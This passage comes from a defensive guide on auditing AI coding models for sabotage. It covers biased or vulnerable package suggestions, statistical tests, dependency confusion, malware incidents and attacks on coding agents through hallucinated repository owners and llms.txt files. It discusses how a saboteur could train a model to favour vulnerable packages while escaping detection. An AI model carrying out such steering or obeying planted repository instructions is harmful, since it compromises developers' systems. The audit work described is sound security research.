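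The date of the fix matters because the advisory can come later. *Software Supply Chain Smells* cites a finding that the median delay between a security fix and its advisory was 17 days. Until the advisory is published, a scanner may report the old version as clean, even though anyone who studies the fix can work out the flaw.

A model without search tools can't take account of an advisory published after its training data ended. But a saboteur might know of a flaw before the public does and train the model to prefer a version that contains it. A scan at the time would miss the flaw, so it makes sense to keep the answers and scan them again later. A late advisory alone is no reason for suspicion. In PinTrace, 18.2% of model-CVE pairs involved a flaw disclosed after the model's cutoff.

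### What could still stand out

If a saboteur makes a model prefer old versions, the effect is hard to tell apart from the many ordinary mistakes models make. In PinTrace, about 41% of the library versions that GPT-5.4 gave had a known CVE. Even if a sabotaged model suggested a vulnerable version every time, seeing one such suggestion would multiply the odds of sabotage by only about 2.4 (1/0.41).

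A saboteur could best avoid detection by having the model suggest a vulnerable version that other models already suggest often. Version 2.31.0 made up 75% of all suggested versions of requests, so a model that always chose it would raise the odds of sabotage by a factor of only about 1.3. The saboteur would gain little, though, because most users would have received that version anyway.

A version that other models rarely choose is more informative. If ordinary models pick a version 1% of the time and a sabotaged model always picks it, seeing it once could multiply the odds of sabotage by up to 100. But an auditor who checks hundreds of packages will see many rare versions. In PinTrace, the ten most common vulnerable versions made up 26.34% of the 6,378 cases. The other 1,279 versions appeared fewer than four times each on average, across all ten models. One rare version is therefore unremarkable,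 but it would be unusual for a model to suggest the same one in most of its answers.

Disagreement with one other model isn't enough to make a choice suspicious. Sonatype compared cases in which Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro advised keeping a version with a High or Critical flaw. Both models did so in 356 cases, only Claude in 247, and only Gemini in 180. Sonatype stresses the overlap, but more than half of the cases involved just one of the two models. The comparison needs several models from different companies, all tested with the same requests and tools.

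A preference that appears only for certain users or in certain contexts could be easier to recognise, because the ordinary bias towards old versions comes from the training data and should be much the same whoever asks. The auditor can repeat a request and change one detail that should not matter, such as the company or project name. If the model suggests a vulnerable version in 40% of its answers to one wording and 60% of its answers to another, about 100 answers to each would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. An auditor who tries many details will get some false alarms, so any difference needs confirming with new answers.

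Such differences can have innocent causes. A request that mentions an old Python version or includes an existing manifest should lead to older packages, so the auditor needs to keep these details constant while changing the rest of the request.

Counting suggestions by CVE as well as by version number can reveal a pattern that version counts miss. One flaw often affects many releases, so a model could suggest five versions of a library, each too rarely to attract attention, that all contain the same flaw. This pattern is worth investigating if other models suggest a mix of releases with and without the flaw, especially if the flaw is easy to exploit and the code the model writes exposes it.

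These signs are plausible but untested. Wang and colleagues studied models as their developers released them, and did not train one to prefer a vulnerable version. Their results give an auditor some idea of what to expect from ordinary models, but not of how often any of these checks would catch a sabotaged one.

### Supplying versions from outside the model

Telling a model to avoid versions with known CVEs does little good. Wang and colleagues repeated the PinTrace tasks with that instruction added. In a separate test, they gave the model a list of versions to use. For each library, the list had the most recent release without a known CVE or, in 8.67% of cases, the release with the fewest known CVEs. The table shows the share of tasks with at least one vulnerable version.

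| Model | Ordinary prompt | Safety instruction | Versions supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 46.2% | 44.0% | 10.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 50.5% | 54.8% | 15.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50.7% | 51.9% | 15.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 54.0% | 54.6% | 25.0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 55.7% | 54.9% | 22.3% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 50.4% | 49.4% | 15.8% |
| Qwen3-235B | 51.7% | 50.8% | 17.0% |
| Qwen3-30B | 36.7% | 36.8% | 23.0% |
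| MiniMax-M2.5 | 52.1% | 50.2% | 19.1% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 51.7% | 49.9% | 27.6% |

The safety instruction never lowered the share of suggested library versions that had a CVE by more than 2.2 percentage points, and for Claude Sonnet 4.6 the share rose from 38.58% to 46.55%. But the instruction did change what the models suggested. With it, seven of the ten models produced more BigCodeBench answers that passed the installation and type checks, and Kimi K2.5 gained 27.62 points. Perhaps the models switched to newer versions that were easier to install but no safer.

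Supplying the versions worked much better and also made the programs more likely to run. The share of BigCodeBench answers that passed the installation and type checks rose from 15.88–77.35% to 78.57–92.22%. Adding documentation about each library's functions brought little further benefit. Some vulnerable versions remained, partly because the models used libraries that weren't on the list and chose the versions themselves.

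Sonatype's follow-up supports this. The company gave GPT-5 Nano, a small and cheap model, a tool that looks up recommended versions, and tested it on 397 difficult components. The model invented versions 6.8% of the time with the tool and 88.9% of the time without it. Sonatype chose many of the components because Nano had invented versions for them before, so the second figure overstates how often the model normally does this.

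An external list of approved versions could also limit sabotage by taking the choice of version away from the model. But in these tests the list was only part of the prompt, and a sabotaged model might ignore it. A safer method is for the build system to check the finished lockfile, including transitive dependencies, against the list and reject any version that isn't on it.

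## Checking whether a real package is favoured without good reason

When an attacker controls a real package, a registry lookup only confirms that it exists, and software composition analysis (SCA) passes it until somebody publishes an advisory. An auditor can still measure how often a model suggests the package. If one model suggests it in a fifth of its answers to a certain kind of request, while other models and most programmers rarely choose it, the auditor should find out why. The reason will often be innocent, because ordinary models also have strong preferences among packages.

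### How strongly ordinary models prefer some packages

Alongside their attack on documentation, Ye and colleagues ran a small test of these preferences. They gave each model a comment asking for a machine learning package, followed by the word `import`, and collected 100 completions from each. DeepSeek-V3 produced `sklearn`, the import name of scikit-learn, every time. GPT-4o produced `sklearn` 89 times and `scikit-learn` nine times.

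The counts come from a temperature of 0, where a model gives nearly the same answer each time, so 100 completions give an auditor little more evidence than one. Ye and colleagues report that the models still overwhelmingly chose `sklearn` at higher temperatures. That is better evidence of a strong preference, but they give no counts for it.

*A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages* (Twist, Harman and colleagues, 2025) tested eight models on 525 Python tasks. Each model used only 32 to 39 distinct libraries. The reference solutions used only 34, so the tasks may not have needed more, although the paper calls the models' range surprisingly small. The results for NumPy, a library for numerical work, are more convincing because it appeared in answers to 192 of the 305 tasks whose reference solutions didn't use it.

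Twist and colleagues also asked each model to write the initial code for five kinds of project, 100 times each. For a database project, all eight models used SQLAlchemy in at least 99% of their answers. They agreed much less on a deep learning project, as the table shows.

| Model | Main library it used most often | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | TensorFlow | 97% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | TensorFlow | 85% |
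| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | PyTorch | 100% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | scikit-learn | 82% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | TensorFlow | 100% |
| Qwen-2.5-Coder | TensorFlow | 100% |
| DeepSeek-LLM | TensorFlow | 100% |
| Mistral-7B | Keras | 100% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet used PyTorch about 95 percentage points more often than the other seven models on average. Even Claude 3.5 Haiku, from the same company, used it in only 25% of its answers. PyTorch is a well-known and sensible choice for deep learning, so nobody would take this for sabotage. A very large difference between models therefore isn't enough to make a package suspicious.

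### Measuring concentration with the Gini index

Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Hand*, measured how unevenly seven models spread their choices among service providers. They used 30 scenarios, such as speech recognition, and counted libraries as well as cloud services. Their measure was the Gini index, which economists use for inequality of income. To calculate it, one lists the n providers from least to most used and writes xᵢ for the number of answers that use provider i:

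```
G = Σ (2i − n − 1) · xᵢ  /  (n · Σ xᵢ)
```

With five providers, the multipliers (2i − n − 1) are −4, −2, 0, 2 and 4. If 100 answers use each provider 20 times, the terms cancel and the index is 0. If all 100 answers use the same provider, the index is (4 × 100) / (5 × 100), or 0.8.

The median index in the study was 0.80. Zhang and colleagues describe the index as running from 0 to 1, but its highest possible value is 1 − 1/n, so the meaning of 0.80 depends on the number of providers, n. With five providers, it means every answer used the same one. With ten, it could mean that one provider had 90% of the answers and the other nine split the rest equally. The most extreme result came from DeepSeek-V2.5, which used Google's services in 98.60% of its speech recognition answers, giving an index of 0.94.

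The Gini index is useful for showing how concentrated ordinary choices are, but it is a poor way to detect steering. If a model replaced Google's speech package with an attacker's package in every answer, the index would stay the same, so an auditor has to compare the shares of individual packages.

### Do models favour their own provider?

*Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?* (Catal, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) did compare individual shares, to test whether models favour the services of the company that provides them. Such a preference would affect packages too, because code that uses a company's cloud service usually needs that company's library.

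The researchers wrote 20 scenarios in which several companies offer comparable services. They tested ten models affiliated with Google, Microsoft/OpenAI, Amazon, IBM or Alibaba, and three unaffiliated models from DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI. For each scenario, they took the share of answers in which a model chose its own company's services and subtracted the share in which the unaffiliated models chose that company's services. This removes much of the preference that any model would have for a popular service.

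In single answers, six of the ten affiliated models favoured their own company by a statistically significant amount. The largest difference was 18.8 percentage points, for Gemini 2.5 Flash. When the models worked as agents writing ten-file projects, the difference rose to 39.2 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 12.2 to 30.8 points for Amazon's Nova Pro. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose Google less often than the unaffiliated models did in single answers, but 16.3 points more often as an agent. An audit of single answers could therefore miss a preference that appears when the model works as an agent.

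The agents also tended to stick with their first choice. When Gemini 2.5 Flash chose a Google service in a project's first file, Google's services made up 90.3% of its choices in four later files with different purposes. An auditor who counted those files as independent observations would overestimate the strength of the evidence.

Catal and colleagues caution that their results are not evidence of intent. They measured what the models chose and did not investigate why. The study included only three unaffiliated models, so some of the difference may come from the popularity of particular services or the quality of their documentation.

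### Comparing shares

An auditor can use the same method for packages. The auditor first groups requests by function, such as reading tables from PDFs or sending email, so that the same packages could meet every request in a group. Zhang and colleagues reduced 145 requirements to 30 scenarios this way.

Requests shouldn't hint at a package. In one scenario from Catal and colleagues, about "Pub/Sub" messaging, every model except Amazon's chose Google Cloud Pub/Sub. "Pub/sub" is a general term, but it is also part of the name of Google's product, so it may have influenced the choice if the prompts used it.

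The auditor then collects answers from the audited model and from several models made by other companies, and tabulates each package's share. When an answer used more than one provider, Catal and colleagues split the credit equally between them. The next table shows an example for one function, with made-up numbers.

| Package | Audited model | Other models, average | Difference in points | Share of downloads |
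|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 35% | 40% | −5 | 45% |
| B | 30% | 42% | −12 | 38% |
| C | 15% | 17% | −2 | 16% |
| D | 20% | 1% | +19 | 1% |

Package D stands out in both comparisons. The comparison with downloads is meant to detect a preference that all the models share, which could happen if somebody planted text on web pages that several companies use for training. In that case, the other models might also suggest D 20% of the time, so the difference between models would be zero.

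Real usage is hard to measure. Download counts include automated builds and installations as a transitive dependency, so a package can have millions of downloads even if few programmers choose it directly. Twist and colleagues used growth in GitHub stars, which users give to projects they like, but they acknowledge that this measure is also imperfect. The number of public manifests that list the package is probably a better measure for the auditor, since it counts direct choices.

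About 100 independent answers from each side would give an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 1% to 10% at the 5% significance level. But five answers to the same prompt aren't independent, so Catal and colleagues kept all the answers to a prompt together when they calculated the uncertainty. They also corrected for the number of comparisons. Without that correction, an auditor who compared 1,000 packages at the 5% level would get about 50 false alarms even if no model had an unusual preference.

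The auditor should also ask the model to change existing code. *The Invisible Hand* describes a case in which one of its researchers asked Gemini 1.5 Flash to debug a program that used Dragonfly, a free speech recognition library, and the model replaced Dragonfly with Google's paid service. An unrequested replacement is a stronger reason to investigate than a choice in new code, because the user had already picked a package. But the Gemini case shows that ordinary models also make such replacements, so the auditor needs to compare the model's replacement rate with those of other models.

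Asking a model which package it recommends isn't enough, because it could name a respectable one and still import another. Twist and colleagues had their models rank the best libraries for each project and found that the rankings were a weak guide to what the models used in code.

### Vetting the packages that stand out

The auditor should start with packages that have a large difference and little real usage. For each package, the auditor needs to check whether it is safe and whether there is a good reason to prefer it, such as a feature its rivals lack. PyTorch would pass quickly. The usual signals help with an obscure package, but an attacker can fake or get around each of them.

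**Age.** A package that first appeared last month has had little time to build a record that would justify favouring it. But age doesn't prove that a package is safe, because an attacker can publish a harmless package early and wait, or take over an old one.

High download counts suggest that other people would have noticed a problem. But an attacker can raise the count with a script that keeps downloading the package, so established projects that depend on it are better evidence of real use. Even real popularity doesn't guarantee safety. Attackers compromised litellm, a Python library that connects programs to many companies' language models, twice in 2026, although people install it millions of times a week.

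The auditor can check who publishes the package and what else they have published. But an attacker can invent a maintainer with a plausible history, or use a stolen password or access token to publish under the name of a real maintainer, whose profile is genuine.

**Source repository.** Whoever uploads a package chooses which source repository it links to, so a malicious package can link to a respected project's code. Even if the link is correct, the package may contain files that the repository doesn't, so the auditor should compare the two. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) describes how litellm's maintainers did this for 20 earlier versions after the first attack on the package. They downloaded each published file, recorded its hash, searched it for traces of the malware and compared its contents with the matching commit on GitHub.

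A comparison like this would have exposed both attacks on litellm, because the source code on GitHub was clean each time. Comparing doesn't help if the attacker owns the project, since the malicious code can be in the repository as well. Some differences are harmless, because building a package can create new files.

**Build provenance.** Some packages come with a signed record of the repository and automated process that produced them, which lets users notice when a release didn't come from the usual process. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) recommends Trusted Publishers, a system in which PyPI accepts releases from a project's build service using short-lived credentials instead of a permanent token.

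litellm adopted Trusted Publishers after the March attack, but this did not prevent the one in October. On 21 October 2026, in LiteLLM's own words, its release pipeline "built, signed and published" a malicious version, 1.107.0. A valid signature showed where the package came from, but the attackers had taken control of that process. There was still a clue in the build record for the project's container image, according to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026). It named the source as `Berri-AI/litellm`, whereas the real repository is `BerriAI/litellm`. The auditor should check the exact repository name in the record as well as the signature.

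**Install scripts.** A script that runs during installation needs an explanation, but malware can run without an install script. The second malicious litellm version in March contained a file named `litellm_init.pth`. Python reads .pth files when it starts and can run code in them, so the malware could run even if no program imported litellm. An auditor should also look for unexpected .pth files and for `sitecustomize.py`, which Python loads at startup too and which the October attackers used.

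Here too, the auditor should unpack the package instead of installing it. Callum McMahon, who reported the March malware to PyPI, inspected the file in an isolated container (Willison, 2026, *My minute-by-minute response to the LiteLLM malware attack*). In October, just running pip to check for the bad version could have started the malware, because pip is a Python program (IT-Administrator, *LiteLLM*).

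**Behaviour in a sandbox.** The auditor can install the package on an isolated machine containing fake passwords and keys, start Python, import the package, call its main functions and record which files it reads and where it sends data. A clean run shows only that nothing bad happened under those conditions. One part of the October malware checked a file on GitHub for the address of further code to download. When researchers from the security company Socket looked at that file, it was empty, so this part would have done nothing worse than read a web page. (Another part stole passwords straight away, which a sandbox could have caught.)

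A malicious network address can also look legitimate. The March malware sent stolen data to a domain that contained the name litellm but didn't belong to the project.

### Using malware detectors

Automated detectors apply many of these checks to every new package, and they can be very fast. Several security companies identified the October release of litellm within six minutes, according to TecnoAndroid's *LiteLLM compromesso* (2026). But one quick detection doesn't show how many malicious packages these detectors miss, or how many harmless ones they flag.

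False alarms matter because nearly all new packages may be harmless. PyPI receives about 700 to 800 new projects a day. Suppose five out of 750 are malicious, and a detector catches 90% of malicious packages but also flags 1% of harmless ones. On an average day, it would flag about 4.5 malicious packages and 7.5 harmless ones. More than 60% of its alarms would be false, even though it would classify about 99% of all packages correctly.

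The proportions would be different if an auditor ran the detector only on a short list of outliers. If one in ten of those were malicious, about 91% of the detector's alarms would be correct, and about 1% of the packages it passed would be malicious. These figures optimistically assume that an attacker who has put effort into steering a model is no better at hiding malware than the average attacker. When comparing detectors, an auditor should ask for both error rates, measured on recent packages that the detectors' developers hadn't seen.

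### The attacks on litellm and telnyx in March 2026

A package that passes every check can later become malicious. On 24 March 2026, attackers uploaded two malicious versions of litellm, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, directly to PyPI. Three days later they did the same to telnyx, a library for a phone and messaging service. PyPI traces both attacks to an access token that leaked through a compromise of Trivy, a vulnerability scanner that litellm's maintainers ran in their build.

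PyPI notes that most malware on the registry arrives as new packages, often with misspelled names. Here, the attackers added malware to packages that people already used. A model that suggested litellm on 23 March was recommending a legitimate package, but a developer who followed that advice the next morning without pinning a version could have installed software that stole passwords and cloud credentials.

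The table shows how long the malicious versions were available, according to PyPI.

| Package | Upload to first report | First report to quarantine | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| litellm | 1 h 19 min | 1 h 12 min | 2 h 32 min |
| telnyx | 1 h 45 min | 1 h 57 min | 3 h 42 min |

The litellm maintainers say the malicious versions were live for only about 40 minutes. PyPI gives a longer figure, which is safer for deciding who might be affected because PyPI runs the registry and carried out the quarantine. The maintainers are also more cautious in their advice than in their figure, asking anyone who installed or upgraded litellm within a window of more than five hours to check.

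People downloaded the malicious versions more than 119,000 times. Based on litellm's normal rate of about 1,700 installations a minute, PyPI estimates that 40% to 50% of installations were unpinned and took the newest version. Pins protected many of the others. For example, the official litellm container image was safe because it pinned its dependencies.

The malware seems to have been discovered partly by luck. It was noticed because it crashed inside the code editor Cursor, according to The Decoder's *Popular AI proxy LiteLLM got hacked with malware* (2026). A more carefully written version might have stayed available for longer.

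SCA could flag the malicious versions only once an advisory existed. There was one by the following day, when Schaumann (2026) pointed a security mailing list to it in *backdoor in litellm version 1.82.7*.

### Repeating the checks

An audit report should say exactly which file the auditor examined, with its version, hash and date, because a general claim such as "litellm is safe" also covers every future release, which no auditor can vouch for.

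Since July 2026, PyPI has rejected new files for any release more than 14 days old. Before that, an attacker with a stolen token could have added a malicious file to a version that people had trusted and pinned for years, though PyPI knows of no case in which this happened. The rule causes little inconvenience. PyPI's *Releases now reject new files after 14 days* (2026) reports that only 56 of the 15,000 most popular packages had added a build for Python 3.14 to a release more than 14 days after publishing it. For newer releases, which the rule doesn't cover, a lockfile with hashes gives protection because the installer will refuse a file that doesn't match.

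All the lockfiles the organisation has used recently also need regular checks against advisories, ideally every day, because an unchanged lockfile that was clean on 24 March could produce an alert on 25 March. Old lockfiles and build logs matter because a malicious version may have been on a machine for an hour before the next update removed it. For this reason, litellm's maintainers published scripts that search build logs for the two malicious versions.

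The auditor should also repeat the comparison of shares, but less often. A new model version, a change to the system prompt or a new search tool can change which packages the developers receive. If the model's preferences stay the same but a favoured package changes owner, the auditor should vet the package again.

### Waiting before installing new releases

A simple defence against attacks like those on litellm and telnyx is to refuse releases that are only a few hours or days old. PyPI calls this a dependency cooldown. In uv, a package manager for Python, the setting looks like this:

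```
[tool.uv]
exclude-newer = "P3D"
```

`P3D` means three days, so with this setting uv ignores anything published more recently than that. pip has a similar option, `uploaded-prior-to`. PyPI recommends setting it for the whole machine, so that it applies to every installation. This matters for agents, which may run an install command without asking anyone.

A one-day delay would have been long enough to avoid both attacks in March and the one in October, when the malicious version of litellm was on PyPI for an hour and 44 minutes. GMO Flatt Security runs a service that holds back PyPI releases for three days, and it reports that none of its users suffered harm in October, according to ITmedia's *Pythonを起動するだけで認証情報が盗まれる LiteLLMに混入した悪性コードの正体* (2026). The company sells the service, but one would expect this result from a three-day delay.

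Waiting works only if somebody finds the malware in the meantime. It would do little against a package that an attacker wrote and promoted patiently, like the bait packages in the PromptMink campaign, which ran for seven months. If every user waited three days, finding malware would also depend more on automated scanners, because fewer people would run into a crash like the one in Cursor.

The main drawback is that security fixes arrive late, as litellm shows too. After the March attack, its maintainers told users to pin version 1.82.6 or earlier until they had verified a newer release. Version 1.82.6 contained no malware, but users who stayed on it were still exposed to CVE-2026-42208, a flaw in the code that checks users' access keys. LiteLLM later disclosed that this flaw affected versions 1.81.16 to 1.83.6.

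Publishing a fix can also make the old version more dangerous. LiteLLM's maintainers argue that attackers with AI agents can use a public patch to work out an attack before users have upgraded. They plan to give organisations the fixes for the most severe flaws privately before publishing them. A user who waits three days to install a public fix is exposed just after attackers have learned where the flaw is.

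The usual compromise is to exempt security updates from the waiting period. Dependabot and Renovate, two tools that update dependencies automatically, do this by default. The exemption should require an advisory in a trusted database, because an attacker who can publish a release can also describe it as an urgent security fix. Before installing such a release early, the auditor can compare its files with the source repository and look for new startup files. These checks would have caught both attacks on litellm.

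## Checking configuration snippets

An auditor who vets a package checks one file from one registry. A few lines of configuration can make the package manager fetch a different file under the same name, and a reviewer who reads only names and versions has no reason to notice. These lines can be in a manifest, a Dockerfile, a build workflow, or a command that an agent runs once and never saves.

### An extra package index

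A model might write this requirements.txt for the PDF script:

```
--extra-index-url https://packages.example.com/simple
camelot-py==1.0.9
```

(The domain example.com is reserved for documentation, so nobody can claim it.) An index is a registry that pip can search, and the first line makes pip search another index as well as PyPI for every package in the file. There are good reasons to add one, since companies keep internal packages on their own index and PyTorch publishes some of its builds on a separate one.

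It is natural to assume that pip tries one index first and turns to the other only if the package is missing. According to pip's documentation, however, no index has priority:

1. pip collects the available versions of the package from every index, and from any other location it has been told to search.
2. It drops those that don't satisfy the requirement and, by default, pre-releases.
3. It picks the highest remaining version, whichever index that comes from.
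4. If more than one index has that version, pip assumes that any copy will do.

Suppose a company has version 1.2.0 of an internal package on its own index, and a stranger publishes a package with the same name on PyPI.

| Requirement | Company's index | PyPI | What pip installs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any version | 1.2.0 | 99.0.0 | 99.0.0 from PyPI |
| Below 2.0 | 1.2.0 | 1.9.0 and 99.0.0 | 1.9.0 from PyPI |
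| Exactly 1.2.0 | 1.2.0 | 99.0.0 | 1.2.0 from the company |
| Exactly 1.2.0 | 1.2.0 | 1.2.0 | Either copy |

The last row shows that a version pin doesn't protect against somebody who copies the version number.

This is dependency confusion, and pip's warning is about strangers on PyPI. In a sabotage audit, the extra index may be the bigger worry. Whoever controls it can offer a higher version of any package in the project, and pip will install that instead of the genuine one. Pinning camelot-py does not protect pandas, which pip installs as a dependency of camelot-py.

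Models could also make ordinary dependency confusion attacks easier. Nesbitt, who helped coin the term slopsquatting, says a model trained on leaked code might suggest the names of real internal packages, which an attacker could then register publicly. He calls this speculative and knows of no documented case.

To see where each file would come from, the auditor can have pip resolve the requirements without installing them:

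```
pip install --dry-run --ignore-installed --only-binary :all: --report report.json -r requirements.txt
```

Pip's installation report lists the URL of every file that pip chose. The `--only-binary` option stops pip from running code in source packages, but the command fails if a package has no wheel. A clean report can become outdated at any time, because the owner of an index can add a higher version. The auditor should also search Dockerfiles and build settings for `PIP_INDEX_URL` and `PIP_EXTRA_INDEX_URL`, because these environment variables have the same effect as the command-line options and don't appear in any manifest.

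Tying each package to one index is safer, and Pipenv, another Python package manager, does this. PEP 708, a proposal for Python, would let installers stop with an error when a package unexpectedly appears on several indexes. Hashes also work if they come from a trusted source, but a hash from the model may be that of the attacker's file.

### Web addresses and Git branches

A manifest can also bypass the registry for a single package:

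```
camelot-py @ git+https://git.example.com/camelot.git@main
```

Here the name is correct and a registry lookup would succeed, but pip never fetches the registry's copy. `main` is a branch, so the code can change whenever someone updates it. The auditor should confirm who owns the repository and replace the branch with a full commit hash, which identifies one exact state of the code. npm's package.json also accepts web addresses and Git repositories.

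Attackers used such an address to hide malware in a campaign that the security company Koi Security named PhantomRaven. Its report, *PhantomRaven npm malware hidden in invisible dependencies*, counts 126 npm packages with more than 86,000 downloads since August 2025. At least 80 were still active when the report came out on 29 October, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Npm Malware Uses Invisible Dependencies to Infect Dozens of Packages*.

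The visible code in these packages only printed a greeting. Their package.json files listed a dependency with a web address instead of a version number. During installation, npm downloaded that dependency from the attacker's server and automatically ran its preinstall script, which collected email addresses, npm tokens and passwords for build services. npm's website doesn't follow such addresses, so it showed "0 Dependencies" for these packages. Koi Security says security scanners also ignored the addresses.

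Koi Security also warns that the attacker could send different code to each visitor, because npm fetches the file each time. This is true of a first installation, but if a project already has a lockfile with hashes, npm should reject a changed file. Searching lockfiles for addresses outside the official registry would also have exposed PhantomRaven. npm 12's default limits on web addresses and install scripts should block the original attack. If a model suggests an older version of npm or relaxes these limits, the auditor should ask why.

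The campaign continued after the report. Endor Labs' *Return of PhantomRaven* identified 88 more packages from November 2025 to February 2026, and 81 of them were still on npm at the time of writing. Some now have malware records, such as OSV's *MAL-2026-1529* (2026), so an SCA tool that uses OSV can identify those packages by name without following the address.

PhantomRaven's connection to language models is much less certain. Koi Security says the attacker chose names that models hallucinate, but its evidence is three shortened versions of real package names. Koi doesn't show a model suggesting any of them. It also says people installed the packages because AI tools recommended them, but gives no example.

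Dependency confusion could explain at least some of the names. Many on Koi Security's list look like companies' internal packages, and Sonatype's *PhantomRaven* found that one package had a version 99.0.0, the kind of number an attacker uses to outrank a private package. The publisher may have been a security researcher, because one of their accounts had "hackerone" in its name and HackerOne is a platform where companies pay researchers for finding security flaws. Even so, the code stole credentials.

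### Guessed repository owners

A GitHub address contains the owner's name as well as the repository's, and anyone can create a repository with the same name under another owner. Users often give only the repository's name and leave the model to work out the owner. In *Beware of Agentic Botnets*, Spira, Cohen and colleagues (2026) tested how often models get the owner wrong and called the attack that exploits these errors HalluSquatting.

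They asked six models, without any tools, for a command to clone (download) each of 15 repositories, 100 times per model. Five dated from 2013 to 2018, and the other ten were from 2025 and trending on GitHub. In a separate test, they had three models clone five recent repositories in Cursor CLI, a coding agent that can search the web.

| Test | Answers with the wrong repository |
|---|---|
| No tools, old repositories | 0.9% |
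| No tools, recent repositories | 92.4% |
| Cursor CLI, when it searched the web first | 6.6% |
| Cursor CLI, when it didn't search | 99.1% |

The 92.4% figure therefore applies to new projects and models that can't look anything up. It also overstates how often an attacker could exploit a wrong answer, because many wrong answers named an existing owner, and an outsider can't register a name that is already taken. Only 27% of the answers about recent repositories gave an owner name that was free to register.

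Small changes in wording affected whether the agent searched. Gemini 3 Flash searched in 99% of runs and got 12% wrong when told to "clone" a repository, but searched in 2% of runs and got 98% wrong when asked to print a command for cloning it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 instead searched more often when asked for a command. An audit that uses only one phrasing could make either model look much safer than it is.

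To test the complete attack, the researchers registered an owner name that models had invented for one trending repository, then tested six coding assistants, with 20 trials for each setup. The assistants fetched the false copy in 35% to 100% of trials and carried out its malicious instructions in 20% to 65% of all trials. The researchers chose a repository for which most of the models invented the same owner, which helps the attacker. They also added the malicious files only to the copy on their own machine, so GitHub's malware detection could not catch them.

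The highest rates come from skills, the add-ons for AI assistants such as OpenClaw. Asked to install 14 skills, ten times each, OpenClaw requested an unregistered name in 127 of 140 trials (91%). But the researchers had picked these skills because assistants tended to misread names of these kinds in earlier tests, so the rate doesn't apply to the marketplace as a whole, which has more than 56,000 skills.

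Spira and colleagues tested clone commands rather than manifests, but a model writing a Git dependency has to guess the repository's owner in the same way. The auditor should find the owner through the project's official website or registry page. GitHub told the researchers that creating repositories under available names is expected behaviour, so users can't count on GitHub to block copycat repositories.

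### Movable tags

Build services such as GitHub Actions run ready-made steps from other people's repositories. Workflows usually refer to these steps by a tag, and Dockerfiles refer to their base image in the same way:

```
uses: actions/checkout@v4
FROM python:3.12-slim
```

Both lines name legitimate publishers, but a tag is only a label that the publisher can move to different code. Publishers move tags to deliver updates, and an attacker who takes over a publisher's account can move them too. The next build would run the attacker's code, even though nothing in the project had changed. Build steps often have access to passwords and publishing tokens, such as the one that leaked from litellm's build in March 2026.

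A fixed hash prevents this:

```
uses: actions/checkout@<full commit hash>
FROM python:3.12-slim@sha256:<image hash>
```

The auditor should look up the commit hash instead of accepting one from the model, and check that the commit is in the official repository's history. GitHub can display a commit from a fork under the original repository's address, so a page that loads doesn't prove the commit is official. Even a step pinned to a hash may download something that isn't pinned.

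Build steps are so often referred to by tag that a tag is almost no evidence of sabotage. A build step from an unfamiliar owner is more suspicious.

### Scripts run straight from the web

Many tools offer a one-line installer:

```
curl -fsSL https://install.example.com/setup.sh | sh
```

Some configuration snippets download a script and run it immediately. Whoever controls the server can change the script at any time, and if the domain has lapsed, that may be a new owner. No manifest or lockfile records what ran. It is safer to save the script, read it, record its hash and then run the saved copy in a sandbox.

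Models can pick up such commands from a vendor's own documentation. Many websites publish a file named llms.txt, which describes the site for AI agents and may include installation commands. webhosting.today's *The file nobody watches* (2026) looked at 110 of these files from the hosting industry and found that none had a signature or checksum. The specification for llms.txt doesn't provide for either.

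In August 2026, researchers reported that some of these files pointed to packages and domains that nobody owned. *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks* (Schneier, 2026) describes their scan of 6,214 domains belonging to defence contractors, Fortune 500 companies and large technology firms. The scan found 8,265 files, of which 120, each on a different site, contained at least one such reference. Ars Technica's *Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed unowned code inside corporate networks* (2026) reports 227 install commands. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers easily trick Fortune-500 companies' AI agents into running arbitrary code* names the researchers' company as Pandex, but gives totals of 8,565 files and 237 references.

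The researchers registered a few of the missing names and published harmless packages that contacted their server when run. Within an hour the server received a connection from a Fortune 500 company, followed by a few dozen more from large companies and startups. Records of which program had started each installation showed that Claude, OpenAI's Codex and Nous Research's Hermes were involved. This is good evidence that agents install such packages on real company machines, though it doesn't show how often.

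According to Хакер's *Ошибки в llms.txt вынуждают Claude, Codex и Hermes запускать чужой код* (2026), a file from Clerk, which makes login software, contained an `npx` command for a package that didn't exist on npm until an unknown person registered the name and uploaded malware. `npx` runs a program if it is already installed and otherwise downloads the package with that name. This would explain why Clerk said the command was safe for an agent that had installed the program with Clerk's own plugin. Clerk has since corrected the file.

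Tom's Hardware also reports that when agents were asked to build a project using all of a vendor's documentation, two GPT-5 models ran the test package at least 90% of the time, and Claude Opus 4.8 at medium effort ran it 30% of the time. The request sends the agent straight to the documentation, so the rates for ordinary requests are probably lower. Most llms.txt files may never be read. Ahrefs, which sells search marketing tools, found that 97% of those on its customers' sites had no traffic in May 2026.

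When an agent copies a command from an official page, the auditor should check that the vendor owns the package or domain, not just that it exists. The auditor should also save a copy of the page, because the vendor may correct it and leave no sign of where the agent got the command.

### Disabled checks

Some suggestions turn off the protections that would catch a substituted file:

```
pip install --trusted-host packages.example.com camelot-py
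```

The `--trusted-host` option tells pip to accept the named server even without a valid certificate. Similar settings include `strict-ssl=false` for npm, `verify=False` in Python code that uses requests, and `gpgcheck=0`, which turns off signature checks in some Linux package managers. Without certificate checks, an attacker who can intercept the connection can send a different file. Intercepting a connection is harder than publishing a bad package, so the setting is more worrying when it appears with an unfamiliar server.

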